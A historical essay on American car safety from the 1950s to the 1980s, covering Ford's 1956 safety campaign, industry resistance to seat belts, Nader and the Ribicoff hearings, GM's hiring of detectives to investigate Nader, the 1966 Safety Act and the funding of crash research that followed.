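Ford also had a weak car to sell that year, because GM had restyled the Chevrolet while Ford had barely changed its own model. Some Ford Division officials believed that the safety campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected. They had reason to defend the campaign, and nobody can check their estimate. Ford's market share rose further in 1957, to 30.4 percent, after its advertisements had gone back to styling, which counts against the estimate.

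The sales figures fit neither side's story well. The campaign probably made little difference to how many Fords people bought.

Demand for the optional equipment is better evidence that buyers cared. About 45 percent of 1956 Fords had the padding, and between 11 and 14 percent had belts. Ford said no option had ever caught on so fast, and pointed out that only a quarter of its customers had ordered an automatic transmission in the first year it was offered. The comparison favors the padding, which cost far less than a transmission. Still, the demand for belts caught Ford unprepared. McNamara told a House subcommittee that suppliers who had been making about 50 buckles a month for aircraft suddenly had to make 1,000 a day, and that dealers ran short.

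Chevrolet is a rough comparison, because it also sold lap belts as an option in 1956 but promoted them little. Few Chevrolets had them, according to Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first*. Promotion does seem to have sold more belts, though the magazine concludes, perhaps rightly, that promoting safety did not sell more cars.

The features also seem to have helped, though the evidence on some of them conflicts. Cornell researchers reported that doors came open up to 60 percent less often in 1956 Fords and that the new steering wheel halved chest injuries. Nader wrote in 1959 that tests had shown no advantage for the wheel, since a driver could still crush the rim down to the hub. Ronan calculates that Ford's retreat delayed belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. That assumes everyone would have worn a belt from the start. Nash Motors put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later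 that people had used only 1,000 of them, so the true number of deaths from the delay must be far lower.

### Why the industry held back

Frederic Donner, GM's chairman, told a Senate subcommittee in July 1965 that devices such as seat belts should stay optional "until a very high proportion of the customers select the item", unless there were compelling reasons to make them standard. The Cry Wolf Project, a website that collects industry statements against regulation, reproduces his testimony. Nash's experience with seat belts supports Donner's commercial argument. George Romney, whose company had absorbed Nash, told Congress that customers had asked dealers to take the belts out.

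But the rule is partly circular, since customers mostly choose from what companies promote and dealers recommend. A buyer who wanted belts also had to pay for two or three hours of labor, which included drilling through the floor. The rule also doesn't cover parts that work without the customer doing anything. Ford, Chrysler and Studebaker-Packard all put stronger door latches on their 1956 cars without waiting for buyers to choose them.

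Weak sales don't explain why GM refused to pay for research either. Its profit in 1955 exceeded $1 billion, so a grant as large as Ford's $200,000 would have cost it less than one five-thousandth of that year's profit. GM must have had some other objection to the Cornell project.

A better explanation is that carmakers feared what the research would show about their cars. One critic whom Ronan quotes thought GM believed that anything that made driving look less than fun would hurt business. GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, responded to Cornell's ejection findings by suggesting that people might be opening the doors themselves to get out quickly. In 1955 he chaired a trade association committee on seat belts. Its report concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving" and that it would be unethical for its engineers to recommend them, citing some members' 40 years of driving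 experience. Ford and Chrysler rejected the findings, and the association never released them. Four years later, Nader wrote that he had found no dissent from the case for safer design in any available report. That was probably true of the available reports, but the committee's unreleased report had argued against belts.

The committee also doubted that carmakers could legally justify offering belts. Fear of lawsuits over hard dashboards probably mattered less, because even Nader, who wanted such suits to succeed, thought someone injured by a car's interior had little chance in court. A company seems to have had more to fear from a belt that hurt its wearer than from leaving belts out.

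The industry had a stronger case when it complained that nobody could measure the benefit of seat belts. Advocates' estimates of the lives belts would save each year ranged from 5,500, in a Cornell study, to Ford's 20,000. Moore himself refused to endorse an exact number. Buyers also could not judge a belt by looking at it. In 1956 Consumers Union put 39 brands through tests that the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had devised, and 26 failed, including belts sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

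GM used uncertainty about seat belts as a reason to wait, when it should have been a reason to do more research. Its evidence that belts were dangerous came largely from an Ohio State University experiment. Researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage with window washers' belts across their stomachs, dropped the cage, and found heart damage and internal bleeding. That was weak evidence about the effect of a belt across a person's hips. When insurers asked the American Standards Association to set a standard for belts, the carmakers' trade association called the idea premature and the project ended. The industry thus helped prolong the confusion it complained about, although the Society of Automotive Engineers published its own recommendations in November 1955.

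### The nut behind the wheel

The remaining explanation is that carmakers sincerely thought drivers and roads were the problem. Many people outside the industry agreed, and an old joke held that the most dangerous part of a car was the nut behind the wheel. At a national safety conference in 1946, President Truman put aside his prepared speech to complain that anyone could buy a car and drive off, even someone insane or "a 'nut'". The resulting program covered accident records, traffic laws, driver education, licensing, policing, road design and publicity, but had no section on protecting people inside the car. According to *Road manslaughter*, an overview of road deaths worldwide, the first response was generally to try to teach people to use the road properly.

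Industry leaders gave this approach their time and prestige. Curtice, who had turned down Moore's request for money, chaired the President's Committee for Traffic Safety, which held four regional conferences in 1956 to set up citizens' groups for safer driving. The committee also promoted an annual Safe Driving Day. On that day in 1955, 89 people died on the roads, up from 81 on the comparable day a year earlier. A single day's count is weak evidence, but deaths for the whole month rose by 12 percent.

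So the belief was probably sincere. It also suited carmakers, because it put the burden on schools, police and highway departments. When Moore asked GM for money, the people there who held this belief had a chance to test it at little cost, but they declined.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had run New York State's traffic safety committee and later became a senator, attacked the reliance on careful driving in "Epidemic on the Highways", an April 1959 article in *The Reporter* that Weingroff describes at length. Moynihan compared telling people to drive carefully with fighting typhoid by asking each family to boil its own water. He argued that nobody could reliably control the temperament of 80 million drivers, but perhaps a dozen people decided how American cars were designed. He also thought that the National Safety Council, the main private safety organization, misled the public by concentrating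 on deaths. The council counted 1.4 million injuries in 1957, while the US Public Health Service's figure was nearer five million, perhaps partly because the two defined an injury differently.

In 1958 Moynihan's committee asked the council to rate the safety features of different cars, which would have let buyers compare them. The council replied that this was against its policy. Moynihan concluded that only the federal government was big enough to take on the carmakers. He accepted the industry's version of the Lifeguard story, including the claim that Ford's sales recovered once it stopped advertising safety. He saw this as an argument for regulation, because the market would not supply safety if safety could not sell. Ronan thinks that safety did sell, and regards the episode as a lost chance to avoid regulation.

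Nader published his article in *The Nation* the same month. He had already criticized car design in *The American Automobile Designed for Death?* (Nader, 1958), a piece for Harvard's law school newspaper. His best evidence came from Cornell's data on 3,203 cars in crashes that caused injury. About 74 percent of the cars had been traveling at less than 60 mph. The Cornell staff calculated that if every driver had obeyed a 60 mph limit, 73 percent of the dangerous and fatal injuries would still have happened. Nader concluded that cars were "dangerous at any speed", a phrase he later adapted for a book title.

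He also answered the argument from consumer demand six years before Donner made it. Even if buyers did not want safety, he wrote, the government already protected them from their own choices when it inspected meat and required prescriptions for dangerous drugs. State laws could not protect car buyers in this way, because states mostly endorsed equipment that manufacturers already fitted. He wanted Congress to give a federal agency the power to set standards.

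Moynihan had borrowed his framework from epidemiologists, who analyze a disease in terms of a host, an agent and an environment. He treated the driver as the host, the car as the agent and the highway as the environment. William Haddon, then a physician at New York State's health department, improved on this by making mechanical energy the agent. A car delivers energy to the body much as a mosquito delivers malaria, so there are several places to interrupt the transfer, including the dashboard.

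Haddon thought drivers' behavior mattered. In New York City, he and his colleagues compared people killed in traffic with others who passed the same places at similar times, and found that the dead had been drinking far more often. He objected to safety campaigns that no one had tested with this kind of comparison.

### The government as a customer

Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama congressman, began chairing House hearings on traffic safety in 1956. He first expected the facts to settle the argument, then spent years trying to pass a law. In August 1964 President Johnson signed a narrow version, which required cars bought for federal use to meet safety standards set by the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. The agency already had the power to set specifications, but had limited itself to equipment that manufacturers offered. Roberts lost his seat that November.

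The agency published its first standards on June 30, 1965, for 1967 models. The 17 items included padded dashboards and visors, safety door latches, seat belt anchorages, and steering wheels and columns that absorbed impact. Ford had sold versions of several of these in 1956. The rules applied only to cars the government bought. Two weeks later, Donner testified in favor of leaving safety to the customer.

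## The Senate hearings, Nader and the 1966 safety law

In March 1965 the federal government was drafting safety rules for the cars it bought and had almost no power to regulate other cars. Roberts, who had pushed the small measure requiring those rules through Congress, had just lost his seat. Eighteen months later Congress gave the government power to set binding standards for every new car, with no recorded vote against it in either house. New research doesn't explain the change, because the Cornell findings that reformers relied on were ten years old.

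### The first hearings

Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat and former governor who had been President Kennedy's health secretary, chaired a Senate subcommittee on executive branch organization. On March 22, 1965, he opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety. He had found that 16 federal agencies had some part in it, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), the last chapter of its history of the subject. By the National Safety Council's figures, traffic deaths had risen from 5.3 per 100 million miles in 1962 to 5.7 in 1964. Ribicoff warned that at that pace 100,000 people a year would be dying by 1975.

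The council's rates are slightly higher than the government's, but both were rising. For decades, until 1961, carmakers and safety groups could defend a policy of better roads, policing and driver education by pointing out that deaths per mile kept falling.

Ribicoff read a newspaper article about the second collision in December 1964 and said it was the first time he had heard of the car as a factor in accidents, according to the Canadian journalist Kenneth Whyte. Whyte's book *The Sack of Detroit* attacks the campaign against the carmakers, and he sets out its argument in Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'*. ACIR had published its first results exactly ten years before Ribicoff read the article.

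Ribicoff's aide Jerome Sonosky went looking for experts and found Moynihan, by then an assistant secretary of labor. Moynihan had hired Nader as a consultant at $50 a day to write a report on highway safety. Hardly anyone read the 234-page report, but Sonosky talked with Nader for three hours and decided he needed no other expert. Nader became an unpaid adviser to the subcommittee.

The March hearings changed few minds. Whyte says that the press and most of the other senators stayed away. Witnesses from the Commerce Department and the health department saw no need for more federal action and praised the carmakers. Moynihan was the exception, and repeated the case he had made in 1959.

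### General Motors and the $1.25 million

The second round of hearings, in July, drew a crowd because Donner and Roche were coming. Some people at GM had wanted to send engineers and lawyers, who would have attracted less attention, but Donner wanted to present the company's record himself. Just before the hearing, GM gave $1 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for traffic safety research. In prepared statements for July 13, 1965, published as *General Motors contributions to automotive safety*, the two men described GM's crash sleds, dummies and high-speed photography, and its part in crash-injury research with Cornell and others.

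Robert Kennedy, the junior senator from New York, asked about some of that research. Cornell had compared the door hinges on GM's cars with those of other makes, and GM's had come out badly. None of the GM executives had seen the survey. "How can you appear before this committee and not even know about that?" Kennedy asked Donner, according to Time's report that month. GM had begun contributing to Cornell's crash-injury work in 1958, through the carmakers' trade association, and its executives were citing Cornell's work in their defense.

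Kennedy then asked how many children had fallen out of GM cars the year before because of a faulty latch. Donner said he didn't know how anyone would find that out. The question was unfair and his answer was reasonable, but Cornell had spent more than a decade studying how people fall out of cars in crashes.

When Kennedy asked what GM spent on safety research, Donner replied, "We don't know, Senator, how to add all these things up." Roche eventually estimated $1.25 million for the previous year. Kennedy asked for the company's profit and, after some evasion, learned it was $1.7 billion. He rounded the research figure down to $1 million and asked whether that was really all.

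The $1.25 million covered only research that GM paid outsiders to do. The two men tried to explain this, but it helped them little because they couldn't give a total. GM later added up everything it spent on safety research, testing, engineering and driver training and arrived at $193 million a year, about 150 times the figure Kennedy had used.

GM's larger figure, $193 million, is no better as a measure of research. By Blumenthal's count, the whole country spent $16.5 million on traffic accident prevention research in 1965. GM's figure is nearly twelve times that, so most of the money must have gone to work he did not count as research, such as testing the brakes on new models. Neither of GM's figures shows how much it spent finding out what a crash does to people. Kennedy was wrong to treat $1.25 million as all of GM's effort, but Donner and Roche had come to Washington specifically to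 defend that effort, and nobody at the company had thought to measure it.

The *Wall Street Journal* called the carmakers' performance dismal. Until then they had been regarded as the experts on cars, and government witnesses had deferred to them. After July it was much harder for them to ask Congress to trust their judgment.

### *Unsafe at Any Speed*

Nader's book came out on November 30, 1965. Its famous first chapter is about a cause of crashes. Nader said the Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engine compact, was prone to spin out of control and roll over. Most of the rest of the book is about what happens to people once a crash has begun, and who had kept that subject out of public discussion.

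Nader was answering a view that GM's president, John Gordon, had stated bluntly to the National Safety Congress in 1961. Gordon complained of "amateur engineers" who wanted federal regulation and thought cars could be made crashproof, and said this would mean giving up on teaching drivers to avoid accidents. Nader's argument relied on the distinction Haddon and DeHaven had drawn between the cause of a crash and the cause of an injury, so it did not require a crashproof car. Even if the driver caused the collision, the manufacturer was responsible for choosing a steering column that could injure him.

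Nader argued that the remedies were known but mostly not in use. He praised Liberty Mutual, which had spent $250,000 over ten years on its two safety cars with Cornell, and thought it a rebuke to the carmakers that an insurance company had built the first prototype. Ford's experimental 1963 Mustang had eight of the same features, but the production car had none of them. But Nader criticized insurers as a group, saying they had known for years which designs injured people and had collected confidential payments from carmakers for some claims without telling their policyholders.

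Nader also attacked the evidence that buyers didn't want safety. The industry often cited the 40,000 Nash cars of 1949 whose owners ignored the seat belts. He said Nash had marketed the belt as a way to hold a sleeping passenger in a reclining seat, hidden it under the seat and left it out of the owner's manual. If he was right, the Nash figures are weak evidence about demand for crash protection, which weakens Donner's argument from consumer demand.

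Much of the book is about what Nader called the traffic safety establishment. The staff who ran the President's Committee for Traffic Safety worked in government offices and gave instructions to civil servants, but groups funded by the car and insurance industries paid most of their salaries. GM's best-known safety researcher worked on roadside safety, clearing fixed objects from the edges of the company's test roads. Nader pointed out that this work took three or four engineers, and that the public would pay to apply the results.

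Ribicoff called Nader to testify on February 10, 1966. "A civilized society should want to protect even the nut behind the wheel," Nader said. He wanted crashworthy cars to be a second line of defense for people who made mistakes, and he gave two principles for designing them. The first was that protection works better when it doesn't depend on people remembering to do something. The second was that engineers can interrupt the events that lead to an injury before anyone fully understands them. The second principle contradicts GM's argument in the 1950s that uncertainty about seat belts was a reason to wait. Military doctors had cut back aircraft cowls without a theory of head injury, and far fewer pilots had died.

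He asked for federal standards and a federal research center that would support independent laboratories and break the carmakers' near monopoly on automotive engineering. He proposed federal help for state crash investigation teams. He also proposed a national statistical office, because the country relied on a private body, the National Safety Council, for its accident figures.

The council replied that carmakers and related industries supplied only about 14 percent of the $2.96 million it spent on traffic programs in 1965, and that carmakers employed 13 of its 201 directors. It also objected that better interiors would have their full effect only if people wore their belts, and that Nader had said little about persuading them to. He never really answered this objection.

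### The detectives

Nader had suspected for some time that someone was following him. Young women he didn't know had approached him in ways he found odd, and private investigators were asking his friends why he wasn't married. When he went back to the Capitol the day after he testified to check his transcript, two men asked a guard where he had gone. The guard alerted a police lieutenant, who told the men to leave. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) reports that when Sonosky heard about it, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

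Shortly before the book appeared, GM had hired a lawyer, who hired a detective, Vincent Gillen, to investigate Nader. GM admitted this on March 9, after press reports, but called it a routine check on whether Nader was working for people suing over the Corvair. Gillen had secretly recorded the lawyer's instructions, which became public only later, in Nader's lawsuit. The lawyer told Gillen that GM wanted something on Nader "to get him out of their hair, and to shut him up", and asked him to look into drinking, drugs, women and boys, and whether Nader, whose parents came from Lebanon, was anti-Semitic.

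Ribicoff summoned Roche to testify on March 22, 1966, exactly a year after the hearings began, and television carried the session live. "I want to apologize here and now," Roche told the subcommittee and Nader. He said he had not known of the investigation while it was going on or when he approved the March 9 statement, and he denied that the detectives had used women as lures. Ribicoff said he had read the detectives' reports and that the $6,700 investigation had found nothing against Nader.

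Roche also worried that people would conclude GM did not care about safety. He told the senators that the company was expanding its research "in all areas of safety", including the second collision. Ten years earlier, GM had refused Cornell's request for money to study second collisions.

Nader sued that November. In August 1970 GM settled for $425,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and Nader said he would spend what remained after expenses on monitoring GM.

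### What the Corvair tests found

GM's lawyers had wanted to protect the company from the Corvair lawsuits, and the government later tested whether Nader was right about the car. In 1970 he wrote to the transportation secretary to demand an inquiry, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that grew out of the 1966 laws, spent nearly two years on one. NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) describes tests in Texas between March and July 1971. The engineers compared how a 1963 Corvair, a later Corvair, a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a Volkswagen and a Renault responded to set steering and braking inputs. They left the driver's reactions out of the evaluation because they could not measure them.

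The dispute was about how the Corvair behaved in a hard turn. Most American cars understeer, meaning they run wide as the turn gets harder and the driver has to turn the wheel further. A car that oversteers tightens the turn by itself, so the driver must ease off the steering. The early Corvair understeered until the sideways acceleration reached about 0.4 g, changed to oversteer between 0.4 and 0.5 g, and reached the limit of control at 0.6 g. According to GM's figures, the limits for the Falcon and the Valiant were slightly lower.

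NHTSA concluded that the change did not create an abnormal risk of losing control, and that the car handled "at least as good as" some others of its time. The limited accident records showed that the car rolled over about as often as other light American cars. NHTSA reasoned in part that few drivers ever reach 0.4 g. In 10,290 observations on ordinary curves, typical values peaked at 0.26 g, and GM's own research suggested that even a driver dodging an obstacle stays below about 0.3 g.

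The finding is good evidence that the Corvair was not uniquely dangerous, but weaker evidence that it was safe. NHTSA had no federal handling standard to compare the car with, ran all the tests on dry pavement, and acknowledged that nobody had yet checked the test maneuvers against real driving. Observations of normal driving also reveal little about the moments before a crash. A panel of three outside engineers reviewed the work, but NHTSA refused a request from Nader's side for independent observers at the track.

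Juries had mostly sided with GM too. The company first lost a Corvair design case in September 1966. By then it had won three, and 17 others had been dismissed or settled, according to Time. Another 133 were pending.

People mostly remember Nader's criticism of the Corvair. Even if he was wrong about that car, this does not weaken his case on crashworthiness, which rested on the Cornell data and on crash tests unrelated to the Corvair's rear engine.

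### From a discretionary bill to a mandatory one

President Johnson promised traffic safety legislation in his State of the Union address in January 1966 and sent Congress his proposals on March 2, a week before GM admitted hiring detectives. The bill would have allowed but not required the government to set safety standards for cars, starting with the 1970 models. Time reported that the administration expected Congress to object even to that.

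The Senate Commerce Committee, which had the power to write the law, held hearings on seven days between March 16 and April 6 (Senate Committee on Commerce, *Traffic safety*, 1966). Ford's vice-president John Bugas, speaking for the industry, proposed that carmakers police themselves through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman. He also said that the companies would have shared safety information if they hadn't feared prosecution under the antitrust laws. The next day the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, read out a letter from the government's antitrust chief, who said that the law had not barred reasonable cooperation on safety devices. The antitrust chief added that the Justice Department was investigating the companies for cooperating to suppress pollution controls.

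The committee also heard about defects. GM was recalling 1.5 million cars because slush could freeze the accelerator linkage and leave the driver unable to slow down. Carmakers often recalled cars quietly, by writing to dealers who did not always tell the owners. Ribicoff asked for every such message since 1960, and the companies agreed to hand them over. Time reported in April that Johnson would now be happy with a tougher, mandatory bill.

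Helen Kahn, who covered Washington for *Automotive News*, described how the industry gave ground. At first it wanted no bill. It then accepted one that gave the federal government optional powers and left the main job to a commission of the states, which Nader believed the industry controlled. After the detectives and the recalls, it asked the House for mandatory standards, but still wanted a large role for the commission. The Justice Department objected that this would let the industry largely decide when to introduce new devices.

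The Senate passed the vehicle bill by 76 votes to 0 on June 24, 1966. The House passed a stronger version by 317 to 0 on August 17, and negotiators from the two chambers mostly kept the House's terms. The Senate approved the result by voice vote on August 31, and the House by 365 to 0. Johnson signed the bill on September 9, along with the Highway Safety Act, which required every state to run a safety program that met federal standards. Nader attended the signing, where Johnson shook his hand without seeming to recognize him.

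### What the Act required

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required the secretary of commerce to issue the first safety standards by January 31, 1967, and revised ones a year later. Companies could not sell a new vehicle that failed to meet them. According to Harry Rosenfield's summary for the National Safety Council's magazine, which the Federal Highway Administration reprints, the standards had to protect the public against unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a car's design, construction or performance. They also had to cover "nonoperational safety", meaning the hazards of a car that nobody is driving. A separate clause addressed the second collision by requiring protection against unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents did happen.

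Manufacturers had to notify buyers, dealers and the government of safety defects, which ended the practice of writing only to dealers. Federal agents could enter factories and inspect records. Each violation carried a civil penalty of up to $1,000, but no related series of violations could cost more than $400,000. GM made about that much profit every two hours in 1964. In April *Time* had written that fines on a popular model might reach countless millions, so the cap was a considerable relief for the industry, though a ban on selling the car was a more serious threat than the fines.

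The research provisions got much less attention. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings*, a law school's study of the inquiry, lists "federal research and testing with results made public" among the Act's requirements. According to Rosenfield's summary, the secretary had to develop and test experimental vehicles, and patents from federally supported research were to be "freely and fully available to the public". The secretary also had to send Congress accident statistics every year and report by the end of 1967 on whether the government needed its own research and testing facilities.

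These provisions removed one of the main obstacles to crash research, because when the federal government pays for research and publishes it, it doesn't matter which companies benefit. The Act did not settle how much money Congress would provide, and the government could meet a duty to do research with little spending. But to write a steering column standard by a fixed date, it had to know at least roughly how hard a chest could hit the column without serious injury.

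Johnson said at the signing that the country knew how to send men into space and bring them home, but did not know whether bad brakes or drunk drivers caused more accidents. He chose Haddon, who had complained for years about this lack of knowledge, to run the program.

### Why Congress acted

*Fortune*'s reporter Dan Cordtz found that many supporters of the bill thought GM's conduct was the most important reason for a tough law. Sonosky predicted as much on the day he heard about the men in the Senate building. According to Weingroff, Nader's book sold steadily but unspectacularly until the scandal made it a bestseller. The scandal over the detectives therefore accounts for much of Nader's influence as well.

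A federal law of some kind was probably coming in 1966 even without the scandal. Johnson announced in January that he would propose legislation, and the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* both ran editorials on the subject before Nader testified, with the *Post* endorsing federal design standards. But that law would have been weaker, because the government could have chosen not to issue standards, and any it did issue would have begun two model years later. The scandal, helped by the recalls, seems to have led to the stronger law. Kahn thought the House strengthened its bill partly to avoid looking as though it had sold out to the industry.

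Traffic deaths rose from some 38,000 in 1961 to about 49,000 in 1965, which helps to explain why Congress acted in the mid-1960s. But the deaths alone don't explain why Congress looked at car parts such as the steering column. It could have responded with driver education and stricter licensing, as Truman's conference had, and the second law Johnson signed did contain a good deal of both.

Cars became a target because a small group had argued for years that they should be. Roberts held hearings from 1956 onward, and the House passed his bill on government cars twice before the Senate did. He got it through in 1964 by supporting Magnuson's bill on medical care for commercial fishermen. Moynihan put Nader on a government payroll, and Haddon supplied the theory. Their ideas were no longer new in 1966. The New York Review of Books argued at the time that the revolt had been building since at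 least 1958 and that carmakers were childish to blame a few critics for it.

Under Roberts's law, the government initially demanded 17 features on the roughly 60,000 cars it bought each year. The trade association got the list softened, but carmakers then adopted about half a dozen of the features more widely, according to Time's 1966 essay *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*. Anyone drafting a national standard could start from that list, knowing that the industry had managed to comply.

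Elizabeth Drew offered a less flattering explanation in the *Atlantic Monthly*. She thought politicians had discovered that car safety was popular and were competing to be seen leading on it. This is probably true of many of the 365 members who voted for the final bill, although the House had backed Roberts's much narrower bill years before the subject was popular. Drew's account doesn't explain why car safety became popular, and for that we still have to look to the deaths, the hearings and GM.

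### Was the industry treated unfairly?

Whyte thinks it was. He describes Kennedy's use of the $1.25 million as an ambush, and the Corvair as a sound car that Nader ruined. He also complains that the subcommittee presented Nader as an independent witness when he was on the Labor Department's payroll, helping to direct the hearings, writing a book that attacked the companies, and sharing research with lawyers who were suing them. Whyte says the detectives found out some of this legitimately, along with Nader's purchase of Ford stock before GM's executives testified.

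He is right about the spending figure, and the tests mostly support him on the Corvair. His complaint about Nader's several roles is also fair, since senators who question an expert ought to know who pays him and who wrote their questions. But none of this weakens the evidence that steering columns killed people, which came from Cornell, Wayne State and the air force and had convinced Ford's engineers in 1955.

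Whyte's larger claim is that the law was unnecessary. He writes in Quillette that by the time Ribicoff's hearings began, the government's buying power had led Detroit to adopt virtually all the interior changes that doctors had asked for, so Congress should have built on that lighter approach. *Time* counted only half a dozen features. The lighter approach was also weaker than he suggests. According to Nader, the agency let company engineers comment on the final draft of the buying standards until it went to the printers. Howard Pyle, the president of the National Safety Council, told Ribicoff that the standards were already changing all cars. Ribicoff replied that the carmakers would not have gone along with some of the items if the subcommittee hadn't called them to testify.

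Whyte also argues that the law achieved little. He rejects the estimate, which Common Dreams (2016) repeats, that the law saved 3.5 million lives, and notes that deaths per mile fell faster in the half century before 1966 than in the half century after. But the rate was rising when Congress acted, and the earlier fall can't show what would have happened without the law. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*, however, attributes most of the reduction in death rates that came from vehicle improvements in the last third of the twentieth century to the standards issued from 1968 to 1984, together with later voluntary changes by manufacturers.

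He writes that buyers would pay for only so much safety, and he calls this a market failure that gave the federal government a legitimate role. Robert Lutz, a former GM executive who disliked both Nader and the book, told the *New York Times* in 2015 that there was "definitely a role for government in auto safety".

Whyte is most persuasive on seat belts. The National Safety Council told Ribicoff in 1966 that belts do nothing for people who don't wear them, and wanted politicians to require their use. Congress preferred regulating a few companies to regulating millions of voters. Nader's principle that protection should not depend on the occupant also favored regulating companies, and according to Whyte he still opposed compulsory belt use in 1983. Canada, Australia and Britain moved faster on belts and drunk driving, and their death tolls fell faster. In 1984, New York became the first American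 state to require people in cars to wear seat belts.

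## How crash research was paid for after 1966

The 1966 Act required the government to do crash research but left Congress to decide how much to spend on it. The carmakers had put up a large sum of their own the year before.

### The gift to Michigan

In 1965 Ford, GM and the Automobile Manufacturers Association gave the University of Michigan $10 million to found the Highway Safety Research Institute (HSRI), now the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute. According to SNAC's *University of Michigan. Transportation Research Institute*, an archival guide, the university spent $4 million on a building and laboratories and $6 million on research through 1972. The $6 million for research was about as much as Nader had once estimated for all the outside crash research he knew of. The companies could easily afford the gift, which was about 0.6 percent of GM's 1964 profit.

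GM had refused to help pay for Cornell's work ten years earlier. One possible explanation for its part in this gift is that it had really changed its mind. Michigan Engineering's article *Roadway safety research and automated vehicle testing join forces at U-Michigan* presents the companies and the government as responding to the rising death toll at the same time. The archival guide goes further, describing the carmakers as "strongly lobbying for a federal program".

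That is hard to reconcile with the industry's position in 1966, when it first wanted no bill and then asked to police itself. The guide quotes the institute's own publications, which may explain the generous wording. Or the "federal program" may have meant research and grants to the states, which would have placed no obligations on carmakers.

The other possibility is that the companies hoped to head off regulation. They made the gift in the year of Ribicoff's first hearings, and GM had given $1 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology just before its executives testified. The new institute's mission also suited them, because it could spend years studying drivers and roads without studying the design of cars. In its own history, UMTRI describes the founding task as analyzing a system of people, vehicles and the environments they operate in.

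The hearings probably prompted the gift, and the companies probably hoped it would count in their favor. Continued industry funding after 1972 doesn't settle the question, because by then carmakers had federal standards to meet and needed the data. But the institute did study the car itself. In the 1970s its researchers worked on making crash test dummies more realistic, and they measured the shape and posture of drivers' bodies in a study that dummy designers have relied on for nearly 40 years. In 1988 they surveyed how parents in Michigan misused child seats, which led to the standard child seat anchor points in new cars.

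They also tracked seat belt use in Michigan from 1984 to 1998. When the state made belts compulsory in 1985, use by drivers and front passengers rose from under 20 percent to more than 60 percent. That supports the National Safety Council's complaint in 1966 that better interiors would not be enough and that politicians should require people to wear belts.

The Michigan gift only partly met Moore's old objection to taking money from a single company, since it came from several donors but all of them sold cars. Government money further reduced the industry's share of the funding. According to the ATLAS Center's *UMTRI*, an undated profile, the institute grew to about 150 staff and a $10 million-a-year research program, a substantial share of it funded by government contracts. Industry still pays for some of the work. In a study done with GM, the institute found that automatic braking combined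 with collision warnings cut the rate at which cars rear-ended others by 42 percent, and that automatic braking for pedestrians cut crashes with them by 23 percent. GM then made five such features standard on most of its 2023 models.

### Rules before research

The Act's deadline gave the new National Highway Safety Bureau less than five months to issue its first standards, which was too little time to run a research program. According to *Safety Research for a Changing Highway Environment*, a 1990 report by the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Research Council, the agency issued 29 standards and proposed 95 more within two years. Many of the early standards were based on the judgment of safety experts or on practices that the Society of Automotive Engineers already recommended. The agency began to invest in vehicle research only after this first round.

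President Johnson (1968) described the same order of events to Congress in May 1968. He reported that further standards had already been issued, and that a research program "has been begun" to give future standards a firm basis.

The first rules therefore largely required what engineers, many of them employed by carmakers, already thought was good practice. They were still worthwhile because companies had been free to ignore recommended practices, and Chrysler's recessed knobs had lasted only one model year.

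Some of the early standards rested on research that the industry had paid for. GM began work on an energy-absorbing steering column in the late 1950s, and its designers had to decide how hard the column should resist the driver's chest. A column that gives way too easily collapses fully in a fast crash and then stops the driver abruptly, while one that is too stiff barely moves in a slow crash and breaks his ribs. The right stiffness depends on how much force a chest can bear. Nobody knew this, so GM's research laboratories and Wayne State University ran embalmed cadavers on crash sleds and estimated the force that breaks a rib cage.

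The government required such steering columns from 1968, the year two of the researchers published their rib cage results. NHTSA, which replaced the bureau in 1970, later estimated that the columns had cut injuries from contact with the steering wheel by 38 percent and the risk of death in frontal crashes by 12 percent.

Windshields improved in a similar way. In the 1960s researchers found that the existing glass was causing many serious facial injuries. Carmakers and their suppliers paid Wayne State to study head impacts, and designers used the results to develop a windshield with an inner layer of plastic that stretches before the head can break through. A 1968 standard required this windshield, and a 1970 standard required a better bond between the glass and the car body. NHTSA credited the two changes with a 70 percent reduction in serious facial cuts and fractures.

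When the agency started its own work on human tolerance, it again built on studies that GM had done or sponsored. Much of what the agency knew about the human body in its early years came from the near monopoly on automotive engineering that Nader had wanted to break.

### What the federal money bought

The bureau spent its research money mostly through contracts. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Executive summaries National Highway Safety Bureau Contractors report* (1969) is a 198-page volume of summaries of the contractors' reports released by the end of February 1969. The bureau's annual report to Congress also had to list every current research grant and contract, according to an abstract from SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. This was a large change from the 1950s, when a carmakers' committee could write a report against seat belts and never release it.

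Funding for crash research was less secure than the legal duty to do it. In March 1969 Robert Brenner, the bureau's acting director, had to ask a House subcommittee to authorize three more years of spending under the vehicle law (Brenner 1969, *Testimony of Robert Brenner*). The Transportation Research Board's series for total federal spending on highway safety research starts in 1975, so it leaves out the bureau's first years under Haddon.

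Haddon had given the bureau a grid for organizing its research. It crossed his three phases (before, during and after the crash) with three factors (the human, the vehicle and the environment), and each of the nine boxes was a place to look for a remedy. The agency's vehicle research focused mainly on the box for the car during the crash. It started with frontal collisions, because they accounted for half of deaths, then turned to side impacts in the mid-1970s and rollovers later. The agency usually left the design of parts to industry and paid for the dummies, injury measures and crash tests that a standard needed.

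The experimental cars were an exception. The Act required the government to develop some, and the program began in 1968. A later version, the Research Safety Vehicle, ran for seven years and cost $30 million, compared with the $250,000 that Liberty Mutual had spent on its two cars with Cornell. The prototypes demonstrated airbags, antilock brakes, more comfortable seat belts and belts that tighten in a crash, and manufacturers put some of these into ordinary cars before any rule required them. One prototype steered and handled worse than production models. The program ended in the early 1980s.

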